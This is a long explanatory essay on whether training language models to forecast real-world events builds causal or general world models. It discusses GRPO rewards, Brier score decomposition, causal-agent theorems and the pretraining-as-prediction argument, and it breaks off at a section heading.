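# Whether learning to predict real-world events builds general world models

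## Forecasting training and the meaning of a world model

Event forecasting means putting a probability on a real-world event, such as an election result, a central bank decision or the end of a ceasefire, before anyone knows the outcome. People have long done this in betting markets and forecasting tournaments. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do it too, and researchers have begun to train them for it. In forecasting training, researchers take a finished model, ask it questions whose answers have since become known, and reward it for good forecasts. People disagree about what this teaches. Some think a model can only get better at predicting elections and bankruptcies by learning how politics and economies work, so the training builds a general model of the world. Others think the model learned this earlier, from text, and that forecasting training mostly teaches it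 to state its confidence sensibly and handle evidence with more discipline.

### One question, from news story to reward

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the question "Who will be confirmed as the new prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July ..." as a sample of the material behind its forecasting model, OpenForecaster. One language model wrote the question from a Guardian live blog, along with a line of background (parliament had scheduled a vote) and a rule for settling it (parliament's official announcement). Another model checked that the article answers the question and removed hints that gave away the answer, Yulia Svyrydenko.

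The forecasting model, Qwen3-8B, is an open model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Its developers released it in April 2025, and its parameters have not changed since. Its training text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, so it can be asked to forecast later events whose outcomes are already known. This makes the method practical, because nobody has to wait for the events to happen. The developers give no official cutoff, but when Chandak and colleagues asked the Qwen3 models for it, the most common answers were October 2023 and June 2024. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes time as the source of supervision, because real events provide the labels and no human annotator is needed.

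A model whose training data ends in 2024 lacks recent news about a vote in July 2025, so the system retrieves some. Chandak and colleagues search an archive of about a million articles and put the five most relevant passages into the model's prompt. All of them date from at least a month before the question resolves, which for this question means mid-June or earlier. They use a fixed archive instead of a search engine because publishers update old articles and search rankings change, and either can reveal the outcome. Leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the model. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish leakage through the evidence given to the model from leakage through its parameters, where the pretraining text already contained the outcome. The first would occur if the model were given an article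 revised on 18 July, and the second if its training text ran into August 2025.

The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a name and a probability that the name is right. Another small language model compares the name with the true answer, accepting spelling variants, and a formula turns the result into a reward. The reward step is hypothetical for this question, because the training questions stop in April 2025 and no model earned a reward for naming Svyrydenko. The process is the same for the roughly 52,000 questions used in training.

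### How the reward changes the model

Forecasting training starts from a model that has already been through next-token pretraining, by far the largest stage of training. In pretraining, the model is given the start of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over a huge corpus, this rewards anything that improves the predictions. For example, a model that has learned who Ukraine's politicians are will better predict an article about the Ukrainian parliament, so it picks up knowledge of politics even though nobody set out to teach it.

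Reinforcement learning differs in that the model has no text to copy. The model produces an answer and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm in this field is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. For each question, the model produces a group of answers, eight in the work of Chandak and colleagues. The algorithm scores each answer and subtracts the group's average from its score. Answers that scored above the average become more likely, and those below it less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that only an answer's score relative to other answers to the same prompt matters.

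As an invented example, suppose two of the eight answers to the Ukraine question name Svyrydenko with a probability of 0.3, while four name another politician at 0.6 and two name another politician at 0.2. Under the reward of Chandak and colleagues, a right answer with stated probability q earns 2 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². The three groups earn 1.51, −0.36 and −0.04 per answer, and the average over all eight is 0.19. Each answer that names Svyrydenko is 1.32 above the average. The wrong answers at 0.6 are 0.55 below it and those at 0.2 are 0.23 below, so training discourages a confident error more than twice as strongly as a cautious one. This applies equally to every token of an answer, including its reasoning. If none of the eight had named Svyrydenko, the rewards would have differed only through q, and the update would have favoured low confidence but not the right name.

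The reward for a right answer includes a constant 1 to encourage guesses on hard questions. Without it, at a stated probability of 0.05, a right answer would earn about 0.10 and a wrong one roughly zero, so the reward would provide little incentive to guess a name.

GRPO in its original form also divides each answer's advantage over the average by the standard deviation of rewards in the group. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), whose result *AlphaBet* (2026) cites, showed that this step can make a model overconfident about yes-or-no events. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, the group's forecasts cluster near 0.7, and the penalty is the squared gap between forecast and outcome. If the event happens, raising the forecast slightly gains reward at a rate of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If it doesn't, the same change loses reward at a rate of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, the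 gain (0.7 × 0.6) and the loss (0.3 × 1.4) both equal 0.42, so the forecast stays at 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two rates the same size. Upward updates then outweigh downward ones because they are more frequent, and the forecast drifts towards 100%. Chandak and colleagues leave out the division for a different reason, to keep updates stable where rewards vary little. Even apart from this flaw, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that forecasts can run to 0% or 100% after enough passes over the outcomes, and suggests stopping early.

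Training set-ups differ in ways that affect what a model could learn. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on prediction-market questions and supplied relevant news headlines. Most market questions are yes-or-no, which gives a model an even chance of being right for bad reasons, so Chandak and colleagues prefer questions whose answer is a name. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) instead let the model run its own searches during training, so the reward trains its choice of what to look up as well as its final forecast.

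### What the Brier score measures

The usual measure for forecasts on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Chandak and colleagues reverse the scale in their version for questions answered with a single name, so higher is better there.

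If an event's chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when q equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. This property makes the Brier score a sensible training reward as well as a test.

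But the score mixes two different merits. To separate them, put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Write n for the number of questions in a group, f for the probability stated there, o for the share that came true, and ō for the share that came true across all N questions. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum n\,(f-o)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum n\,(o-\bar o)^2 \;+\; \bar o\,(1-\bar o)$$

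The sum on the left is calibration error, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happened. It is near zero when, for example, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. The sum after the minus sign is resolution, or discrimination, which measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that do not. The remaining term is the variance of the outcomes, which depends on the questions, not the forecaster.

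Suppose 30 of 100 questions resolve yes. A forecaster assigns a probability of 0.8 to 40 of the questions, and half of those resolve yes. The forecaster assigns 0.2 to the other 60, and a sixth of those resolve yes.

| Stated probability | Questions | Happened | Observed frequency | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 20 | 0.500 | 0.0360 | 0.0160 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 10 | 0.167 | 0.0007 | 0.0107 |
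| All | 100 | 30 | 0.300 | 0.0367 | 0.0267 |

The outcome variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the score is 0.0367 − 0.0267 + 0.21 = 0.220. This is slightly worse than the 0.210 from forecasting the base rate of 30% for every event. The forecaster can partly distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, since events in the 0.8 group happen three times as often as those in the other group, but the penalty for overconfidence (0.0367) is larger than the benefit from this distinction (0.0267).

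Suppose we replace every forecast of 0.8 with 0.5 and every forecast of 0.2 with 0.167. Calibration error falls to zero and the score falls to 0.183, a 17% improvement. No question has moved from one group to the other, and the forecaster has learned nothing about any of the 100 events. The relabelling requires only two numbers about the forecaster's track record, which are easy to calculate from a set of resolved questions.

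Another forecaster might keep the crude labels 0.8 and 0.2 but sort the questions better, so that 25 of the 40 in the high group happen and only 5 of the 60 in the low group do. This forecaster scores 0.160, and had to recognise five coming events that the original forecaster missed and drop five false alarms to get there. Relabelling and better sorting would both appear in a results table as a better Brier score. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* puts the gains from two early training runs on outcomes at 5 to 10%, less than relabelling achieves here. A gain of that size could therefore come from relabelling alone, though an invented example can't show whether it did in those runs.

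Many papers also report expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between stated confidence and observed frequency. In the example, it starts at 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.033 = 0.14 and drops to zero after relabelling. Real forecasts take many values, so analysts first sort them into bins, and the result depends somewhat on the bins. ECE alone is a poor guide to knowledge, because the forecaster who says 30% to everything has an ECE of zero despite having no discrimination.

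### Three things "world model" can mean

If a model's discrimination does improve, we still need to know what kind of knowledge improved it. "World model" has no agreed definition. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* collects several from the research literature. Some require only an internal representation that simulates aspects of the outside world, while others require it to preserve causal structure. Mitchell also describes a scheme by Jacob Andreas of MIT that orders models by the questions they can answer. A lookup table returns only memorised answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be at other times. Working out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity.

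An orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, predicts planetary positions well but contains no account of why planets move. This makes it an awkward case for anyone who infers understanding from good forecasts.

Saying that a forecasting language model has a world model can mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that the model *tracks the state of affairs*, such as who holds office in Kyiv, whether parliament has scheduled a vote, and which names are in circulation. A stronger claim is that it *answers questions about interventions*, meaning changes that somebody imposes on a system from outside, such as what would happen to a government if a foreign donor suddenly cut its aid. Past cases of falling aid may mislead here, because donors often cut aid to governments that were already in trouble, and a model that has learned only the correlation will treat the cut as the cause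 of the trouble. A third claim is that what the model learned *carries over to new tasks*, so that practice on elections and company news improves its work on drug trials or policy advice. This can be true even if the model can't answer questions about interventions, because some habits, such as modesty about one's own confidence, are useful in many fields and require no causal knowledge.

Advocates of forecasting training claim that what a model learns carries over to other tasks, and at least imply that this includes predicting the effects of interventions. The 2026 post *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, from the blog Metal Ivy, argues that a model trained this way ends up with "a better long term world model" and so gives better advice. Advice requires predictions about interventions, because somebody who asks whether to take a job wants to know what would follow from taking it,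 which can differ a good deal from how people in such jobs usually fare. The training described in the post accordingly included personal questions of the form "If I do X, will I regret it?" Chandak and colleagues are more cautious, writing that training at larger scale "may lead to emergent improvements" in skills a strong forecaster needs, which they list as reasoning about uncertainty, seeking out information, and updating a world model. They are expressing a hope, partly about using a world model well, which presupposes that the model has one.

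The other side grants that language models track the state of affairs but credits pretraining (and, for recent news, retrieval). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, goes much further, asserting in a passage that Mitchell quotes that predicting the next word already teaches a network "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world and of people's motives. If he is right, forecasting training has little left to build. A sceptic who thinks that neither stage produces a causal model, and that forecasting training only refines the probabilities, can also conclude that it adds little. The dispute is about what forecasting training *adds*, so people who disagree completely about pretraining can still take the same side.

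Better scores on ordinary forecasting questions are therefore limited evidence that a model has learned a general world model. They can show that it tracks events more closely, provided that it has become better at discrimination, which means separating events that will happen from those that won't. Testing whether it can predict the effects of interventions requires questions about imposed changes. To show that the skill transfers, the model must also be tested in fields absent from its training, on more than calibration, because a general habit of caution could otherwise be mistaken for a general world model.

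### What depends on the answer

In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), Lukas Finnveden argues for advancing AI's ability to understand and predict the world ahead of its ability to build new technologies, so that governments and AI companies have better information for their most important decisions. He says his probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if people held reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about that risk. He favours projects such as automating the writing and resolving of forecasting questions, which is how the Ukraine question was produced about a year later. He gives reasons to think AI could improve at one ability without improving equally at the other, since building usually has faster feedback and is easier to model mathematically with precision. He suspects, but is not confident, that favouring understanding is good.

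The objection is that such training would speed up AI in general. Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in *Open problems in AI X-Risk*, use the term "capabilities externalities" for the way safety research can make AI more capable in general as a side effect. They advise researchers who want models to weigh the consequences of actions to rely on the world models that AI systems already have rather than build better predictive ones. Their advice is about machine ethics, but it applies easily to forecasting training, whose advocates promise a better predictive world model.

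The strength of the objection depends on what the training does. Woodside and Hendrycks count work on plain accuracy as work on general capabilities, and they treat calibration as a separate topic. If forecasting training mainly reduces calibration error, their worry barely applies, and Finnveden's project gives models honest confidence about things they had already learned, which is useful but limited. If it builds causal knowledge that carries over to other work, it does more for public judgement but also speeds up capabilities more. Finnveden expects a mixture. He writes that models start with some understanding from pretraining, and that effort on forecasting tasks will partly raise their abilities and partly draw out what is already there. The Metal Ivy post answers safety worries differently, arguing that a forecaster that only returns probabilities is less dangerous than an agent that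 acts. That may well be true, but developers might still use the same training in their next agent.

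## The case that predicting outcomes builds a model of the world

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, thinks large language models are a dead end, and his reason is the best starting point for a defence of forecasting training. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models can predict "what a person would say" but not "what will happen". People have models of the world, but he thinks a system does not acquire one by mimicking their words.

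Sutton thinks real prediction needs ground truth (you predict and then see what happened) and surprise (the predictor changes when something unexpected happens). He thinks a chatbot in conversation has neither. It can guess the user's reply if asked, but even an odd reply doesn't change the network. Patel objected that next-token prediction does work this way, because the model guesses and then updates on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response.

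Patel has a point about pretraining, where every token does come from outside the model and every error does adjust its parameters. But the token comes from a writer. Suppose (this is invented) that most articles in early July 2025 had tipped somebody other than Svyrydenko as Ukraine's next prime minister. A model pretrained on those articles does better by naming the favourite, because that is what the journalists wrote. In forecasting training, the reward goes to the name that parliament confirmed. The two kinds of training pull apart wherever informed writers were wrong, and there outcomes can teach something that commentary can't. (Pretraining text also includes reports of how things turned out, which matters a good deal to the opposing case.)

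Sutton's views are an awkward fit for this argument, though. He describes knowledge as being about what follows from an action or which events follow other events, and forecasting questions mostly cover the second kind. He wants an agent to learn the consequences of its actions from everything it senses, with reward as a small part of that, whereas a forecasting model gets one number per answer. He also wants the system to keep learning throughout its life, and he rejected Patel's suggestion that a language model could be the starting point.

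Sutton's doubts about generalisation are the most serious problem for the argument for training on forecasting. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, finds a solution to the problems in the training data. Sutton says that if several solutions exist, nothing in the algorithm favours the one that carries over to new cases. His distinction can support that argument, but it also needs a separate reason to expect that good forecasts come from knowledge that works elsewhere.

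### What the advocates hope for

Advocates mostly state that reason as a hope. Chandak and colleagues hope for "emergent improvements" in skills that the reward does not score directly. One is Bayesian updating, which means revising a probability according to how much better new evidence fits one possibility than another. Chandak and colleagues count such skills among the "long-standing challenges in the quest for general intelligence".

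*Forecasting as a New Frontier of Intelligence*, a 2026 workshop at the large machine-learning conference ICML, similarly describes forecasting as "often viewed as a hallmark of sophisticated intelligence" because it requires a system to absorb patterns in a changing environment and reason about consequences. Good forecasting may require these abilities, but training on outcomes may not produce them. Absorbing patterns is also a weaker requirement than knowing causes, although the organisers list causal inference among the workshop's topics.

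*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, a position paper by Sang-Woo Lee and three colleagues, sets out the most detailed programme. They want to expand training sets from about 10,000 questions to more than 100,000. The questions would come from prediction markets, from public databases on subjects such as economics, armed conflict, health and climate, and from text on news sites, Wikipedia and in research papers. They aim to develop search and reasoning abilities that generalise, which general-purpose agents could then use, for example, to estimate whether an experiment will succeed before a laboratory pays for it.

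Lee and colleagues expect a model with real understanding to make coherent predictions. If it understands an election, it should also give sensible probabilities for whether a candidate will lead the October polls and whether two candidates will form an alliance, since these events share causes with the result. They propose also rewarding the model for its answers to such subquestions. This would expose a model that guesses each answer separately, but not one that reverses cause and effect, because that model can still give coherent probabilities for both the cause and the effect.

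They also identify a weakness in their programme. A model can rarely reach the right answer in mathematics without sound steps, but a forecaster can earn reward for a confident guess with no evidence behind it. One of their remedies is a second model that judges the quality of the reasoning. If they need this second model, reward for outcomes may not be enough to produce the reasoning they want.

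### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets out the whole argument, so the version below combines their points and makes the step about causes explicit.

1. Outcomes cannot be copied from text. When the model answers, no document available to it reports what happened, so it has to work out an answer.
2. The questions span many fields. Knowledge that helps with elections, company results and court rulings alike earns more reward than a trick that works for one of them.
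3. Conditions change. A surface pattern, such as "incumbents usually win", fails once the circumstances behind it are gone.
4. A model of causes keeps working through such changes, because it includes the circumstances on which each pattern depends.
5. Training that goes on rewarding good forecasts therefore pushes a model towards a model of causes.

Whether a model can copy outcomes instead of predicting them depends on how developers prepare the questions. When Chandak and colleagues generated their questions, more than 40% of those they selected contained the answer, even though they had told the question-writing model to avoid this. In a test run, training on 30,000 questions without removing these answers made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. Training reinforces the easiest way to get a good score, which is forecasting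 only once developers have removed the shortcuts.

With those routes closed, a model can learn things from outcomes that it did not learn from text. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and others on predicting which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. Existing models did no better than chance, although they had knowledge of the individual papers. After training on 7,000 pairs of ideas, and with access to older papers, a model picked the winner in 77% of 1,500 later pairs. That is a large gain, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether the model learned why some ideas work or just which kinds of idea were doing well at the time.

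The breadth of the questions is weaker evidence for a general world model than it seems. A network can improve across many fields by learning patterns they share, and those patterns may be shallow. For example, the rule that things usually stay as they are is useful for predicting wars, share prices and government cabinets, but it contains no causal knowledge. A network with billions of parameters could also store many separate heuristics instead of a general model.

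The argument therefore depends mostly on changing conditions. Two mathematical results on this point, both from researchers at Google DeepMind, are the closest thing the argument has to a proof.

### What an agent must know to cope with change

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask whether an agent can cope with changed conditions without a causal model. They represent the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and the state of the environment.

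Their theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- The decision does not influence the parts of the environment that determine the score. Prediction usually satisfies this, since a forecast rarely changes the event.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so no single answer is always right.
- The agent does well, without retraining, after every *local intervention* and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, for example by fixing its value or flipping yes to no. The agent knows which change has occurred.

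Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment. The doctor must judge these patients' risks correctly without trial and error.

Under these assumptions, an observer who sees only the agent's decisions can reconstruct the causal network's arrows and probabilities for every variable that influences the score, except in a few finely balanced environments. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible score, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causes. For small shortfalls, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions for all these changed conditions.

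In an invented record of 100 countries, 40 have had their aid cut by donors and have a government in crisis, 40 have neither, 10 have only the cut and 10 have only the crisis. A forecaster who has learned this record gives an 80% chance of crisis where donors have cut aid and 20% elsewhere, and nobody can do better on these data. The record fits two causal explanations equally well, because cuts may cause crises or crises may lead donors to cut aid. The two explanations lead to different forecasts only if a cut is imposed for an outside reason, such as a new government in the donor country wanting to spend the money at home.

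| | If cuts cause crises | If crises cause cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of crisis where donors chose to cut | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of crisis where outsiders impose a cut | 80% | 50% |
| Point at which the agent starts to buy | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.8 |

The last row shows how the proof works. The agent can buy a ticket for 40 cents that pays a dollar if the government is in crisis, so it should buy whenever the chance of a crisis is above 40%. It must decide before learning anything about the country, but it knows that a lottery will determine what outsiders do. With probability *p* they impose an aid cut, and otherwise they rescue the government and no crisis occurs.

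The chance of a crisis is then *p* times the chance under an imposed cut. An agent that decides well starts buying when this chance reaches 0.4, which happens at *p* = 0.5 if cuts cause crises (0.5 × 0.8) and at *p* = 0.8 if they don't (0.8 × 0.5). An observer can therefore infer the direction of causation from the value of *p* at which the agent starts buying, without knowing how the agent works internally. Richens and Everitt repeat this with many mixtures until the switching points determine the whole causal network.

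This theorem is stronger than the argument needs. The advocates need only the claim that a causal model keeps working when conditions change, and the theorem adds that any agent which copes with every such change must have the information contained in a causal model. But the theorem describes an agent that already copes with these changes, and training might never produce one. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that if the training data cannot determine which causal model is right, the agent cannot learn it and so will not generalise. In the example, a model could train on the 100 countries indefinitely without learning the direction of causation.

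### What an agent must know to pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the goals and keeps the environment the same. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. In each state, an action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a chain of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state and then performing a certain action there, or a choice between such chains. The number of subgoals is the depth, *n*. The agent must come within a fraction δ of the best achievable success rate on every goal up to that depth.

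From such an agent's choices, an observer can estimate the probability *P* that an action leads to a given state, and the error of the estimate has an upper limit:

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If a transition has a probability of 0.7 and the agent's success rate is within 10% of the best possible, the error is at most 0.22 at a depth of 11 and 0.07 at a depth of 101. Agents that can handle longer chains must therefore have more accurate models.

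The proof again relies on the point where an agent switches its choice. For example, a robot must try ten times to open a sticky door that opens on 70% of attempts. Beforehand, it must commit to one of two goals, that the door opens at most *r* times or that it opens more than *r* times. A good agent chooses "more than *r*" when *r* is small and switches to "at most *r*" when *r* reaches 7, the median number of openings. An observer who sees the switch at 7 can infer that the door opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more attempts would narrow the range.

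The guarantee covers only agents that do well on every goal, but the result may also hold for some agents that don't. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely on some goals, and could still recover the probabilities from them with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) draws on this result to argue that general agents need world models, and describes a language model that simulates the environments in which agents act. Such a model is closer to what Sutton asked for than event forecasting, because it predicts what follows an action.

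Two other findings in the same work are less encouraging for forecasting. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues goals only one step ahead needs no world model, because it can know which action is best without knowing how likely any outcome is. They also show that when two variables change together and one causes the other, an agent can plan perfectly for any goal from the joint probabilities alone, without knowing which variable is the cause. Handling many tasks in a stable world therefore takes less causal knowledge than coping with a changed one. This further weakens the argument from breadth, because a model could answer questions in a hundred fields without needing to know whether aid cuts cause crises or the reverse.

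### A forecaster watches one history

The 2024 theorem fits event forecasting in some respects. It covers prediction tasks, and the news articles in the prompt give a forecaster at least a rough account of how conditions have changed. But the theorem requires good performance after every local intervention, and a forecasting model encounters only the changes that happened. Nobody can rerun July 2025 with a different parliament in Kyiv, so each question has one outcome. A model that has the direction of causation backwards can therefore score as well as one that has it right, as long as donors behave as they always have.

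The 2025 theorem applies less well to forecasting, because a model that answers forecasting questions has no chain of subgoals to pursue and sees only a small part of the political world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part, which helps with the second problem. But the original proof also assumes that the probabilities governing the environment never change, and the argument for forecasting training depends on those probabilities changing.

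An advocate can reply that history is full of natural experiments. Elections, wars, epidemics and new laws constantly change conditions, often for reasons unrelated to the event in question. When a new government in a donor country cuts aid to save money at home, it does something close to the imposed cut in the example. Many countries and companies also go through such changes at different times, so a large set of questions is more like a collection of small histories than a single one. Richens and Everitt lend this some support, since they expect an agent that copes with a smaller set of changes to still have some causal knowledge, though less than the full network.

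In the aid example, if cuts do cause crises, about 16 cuts imposed for outside reasons would on average be enough to favour that explanation by 20 to 1. News reports often include the reason a donor cut aid, which a table of cuts and crises does not, so a model that reads them has a chance of telling an imposed cut from an ordinary one.

Clean cases are hard to find across enough of the world. Some donors cut aid because they see trouble coming, and a learner that mistakes these cuts for imposed ones will draw the wrong conclusion. The data also cover a short period. The outcomes in Chandak and colleagues' main training set run from January 2024 to April 2025, and in those sixteen months some things changed often while others, such as military alliances, changed slowly or not at all. Lee and colleagues similarly worry that a model trained only on economic data from boom years may do badly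 in a recession. Journalists' choices about what to report also affect which events become questions, and Richens and Everitt mention selection bias as a kind of shift that doesn't fit naturally into their framework of interventions.

Lee and colleagues suggest training on alternative versions of real events. In their example, SpaceX's third Starship launch, a success in March 2024, becomes a failure, with invented news articles leading up to it. The model being trained would then have to reason from the articles because it could not rely on memory. This might well teach it to use evidence. It is less likely to learn anything new about rockets, because a language model writes the articles, and they can only reflect what that model has already learned about how launches fail.

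Even clean natural experiments have little influence on the reward if they are rare. Suppose crises cause aid cuts, and one forecaster knows this while another believes that cuts cause crises. Both give an 80% chance of crisis after an ordinary cut. After a cut imposed from outside, the first correctly says 50% and the second still says 80%, which adds (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09 to the second's expected Brier score. If 2% of the questions about countries with aid cuts follow an imposed cut, the average scores are 0.1618 and 0.1636, a difference of about 1%. If 30% do, the scores are 0.187 and 0.214, and the reward favours the first forecaster much more strongly. A developer who wants forecasting training to teach causes should therefore look for questions that follow sudden changes from outside, rather than use whatever questions the news supplies.

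## The case that next-token pretraining already supplies the model

A language model's pretraining text already covers many sudden changes, such as coups, bank runs, new laws and withdrawn aid. It usually includes what happened next, and often someone's explanation of why. Some people think that learning to predict this text builds a world model, and teaches most of what advocates hope to get from forecasting training.

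### Text as a trace of the world

Sutskever gave the argument its best-known form in a March 2023 conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, quoted in *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model* (Miessler, 2026). He called text "a projection of the world" and said that to compress its statistical correlations really well, a network has to represent the process that produced it, even though the network may seem to learn only the correlations.

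Predicting text better is equivalent to compressing it into fewer bits. If a model gives the next token a probability *p*, a program can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a token with a probability of 1/64 takes six. Next-token training minimises the average number of bits per token.

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 reports of central banks raising, cutting or holding interest rates, a third of each. A model that has learned only these frequencies has a loss of 1.58 bits per decision. Another model has learned that banks tend to raise rates when inflation is high, and it assigns 80% probability to the decision each bank took. Its loss is 0.32 bits per decision, or about 12,600 bits less over the corpus. It could reduce the loss further by memorising every decision, but that would use far more of the network's capacity than one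 rule about inflation, and the rule also helps predict later passages about mortgages and exchange rates.

This explains why a network of limited size should learn rules rather than lists, but it doesn't show that the rules are causal. As with aid cuts and crises, the correlation alone gives the full saving. Sutskever's step from correlations to the underlying process therefore doesn't follow from the arithmetic, though it is a plausible guess about what large networks do.

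Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that training on human writing need not limit a model to human ability, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. It is easy to multiply 89 by 97 and write "8,633 = 89 × 97", but a reader who sees only "8,633 =" has to factor the number to predict the rest. Similarly, anyone can make a mistake, but predicting which mistake a person will make takes a close understanding of that person.

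Two of Yudkowsky's other examples matter more for forecasting: the results sections of scientific papers and news stories about what happened on a particular day. The model has to predict results that the writers only had to observe, and he suggests that perhaps no human could have predicted some of the news stories. This also partly answers Sutton's complaint that language models learn only what a person would say, because what a reporter says about a vote depends on how the vote went.

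Yudkowsky concedes that GPT models will not factor large numbers, even though training would reward them for it. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that the post shows only that the training task is prediction, not what kind of system the training produces. Another, who defended the post, agreed that the best possible score on a task is little guide to the score a particular system can reach. The argument does establish that next-token training keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level, but how much of that ability a real network acquires has to be determined by experiment.

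### A news report as a resolved question

An invented report of the vote in Kyiv might read, "17 July 2025. Parliament on Thursday confirmed Yulia Svyrydenko as prime minister." When the model reaches the word "confirmed", it has a date, an institution and a verb, and it must assign probabilities to the name that follows. If it gives Svyrydenko 0.3 and a rival 0.6, its loss on her name is −log₂ 0.3, or 1.74 bits, and training raises the probability of that name. If parliament had chosen the rival, the loss would have been 0.74 bits.

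Statisticians call this penalty the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score. A single sentence therefore supplies a question, a forecast, a resolution and a penalty without anyone having to write the question, and news archives contain millions of such sentences.

In one respect, training on the sentence works better than forecasting training. GRPO cannot teach a model a name that appears in none of its own answers, but next-token training always raises the probability of the right name, even if the model had given it one chance in ten thousand. The rest of the article usually also explains who backed her and why the president wanted a change, which gives the model more to learn from than a reward, which is a single number.

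However, a sentence that reports an outcome tests prediction only if no earlier text in training has revealed that outcome. Most news reports have a headline, and if the headline is "Svyrydenko becomes prime minister", the model can copy the name. Developers also usually shuffle their pretraining text, so the model may have trained on an encyclopedia entry about Svyrydenko's government long before it reaches the report of the vote, and can then recall the name instead of forecasting it. Nobody arranges pretraining to produce many sentences that are the first to reveal an outcome.

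The evidence is mixed on whether a model trained on shuffled text keeps track of what people knew at the time. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features, and found some features associated with reasoning from what was known at a given date and others associated with hindsight. When they amplified the date-conscious features while the model made forecasts in a different field, it relied substantially less on hindsight and its general reasoning held up. Changing the hindsight features had no effect. Pretraining, or the later stages of ordinary training, had evidently given the model the ability to reason from what was known at the time, though the model did not fully use this ability unaided.

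Models can also retain the order in which they learned things. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on six sets of facts in sequence, each about different entities. The model's average internal activity for each set lay along a straight line in training order, and a simple classifier could tell entities in the first set from those in the last with more than 90% accuracy. This would help a forecaster if developers trained it on news in date order, but when the text is shuffled, the order of learning is unrelated to the order of events.

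### From the chance of a sentence to the chance of an event

The probability that a text continues in a certain way is also a different quantity from the probability that an event happens. A reader who sees the word "confirmed" already knows that parliament has confirmed somebody, so the sentence doesn't help predict whether the vote will take place. The probability that Svyrydenko wins is spread over several wordings, since the reporter might have written "the economy minister" instead of her name.

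Selective news coverage also distorts how often events appear to happen. Imagine 1,000 banks in difficulty, of which 10 fail within the month. The press reports all 10 failures but only 20 of the 990 survivals. In these 30 stories, a third of the troubled banks fail, and a model that took this for the chance of failure would overestimate it by a factor of 33. Journalists also list the warning signs after a bank fails, but don't write up the same signs at banks that survived.

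Defenders of pretraining can say that a good enough predictor learns the habits of the press as well as the behaviour of banks, and also reads regulators' statistics that cover every bank. That seems right, but the model still has to separate press habits from bank behaviour when someone asks it for a probability. Unlike next-token prediction, forecasting training rewards the model for doing this in the probabilities it gives. If the model confuses the two, this training could correct that without teaching it anything new about banks, as people who credit pretraining would expect.

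### What researchers can read out of a frozen model

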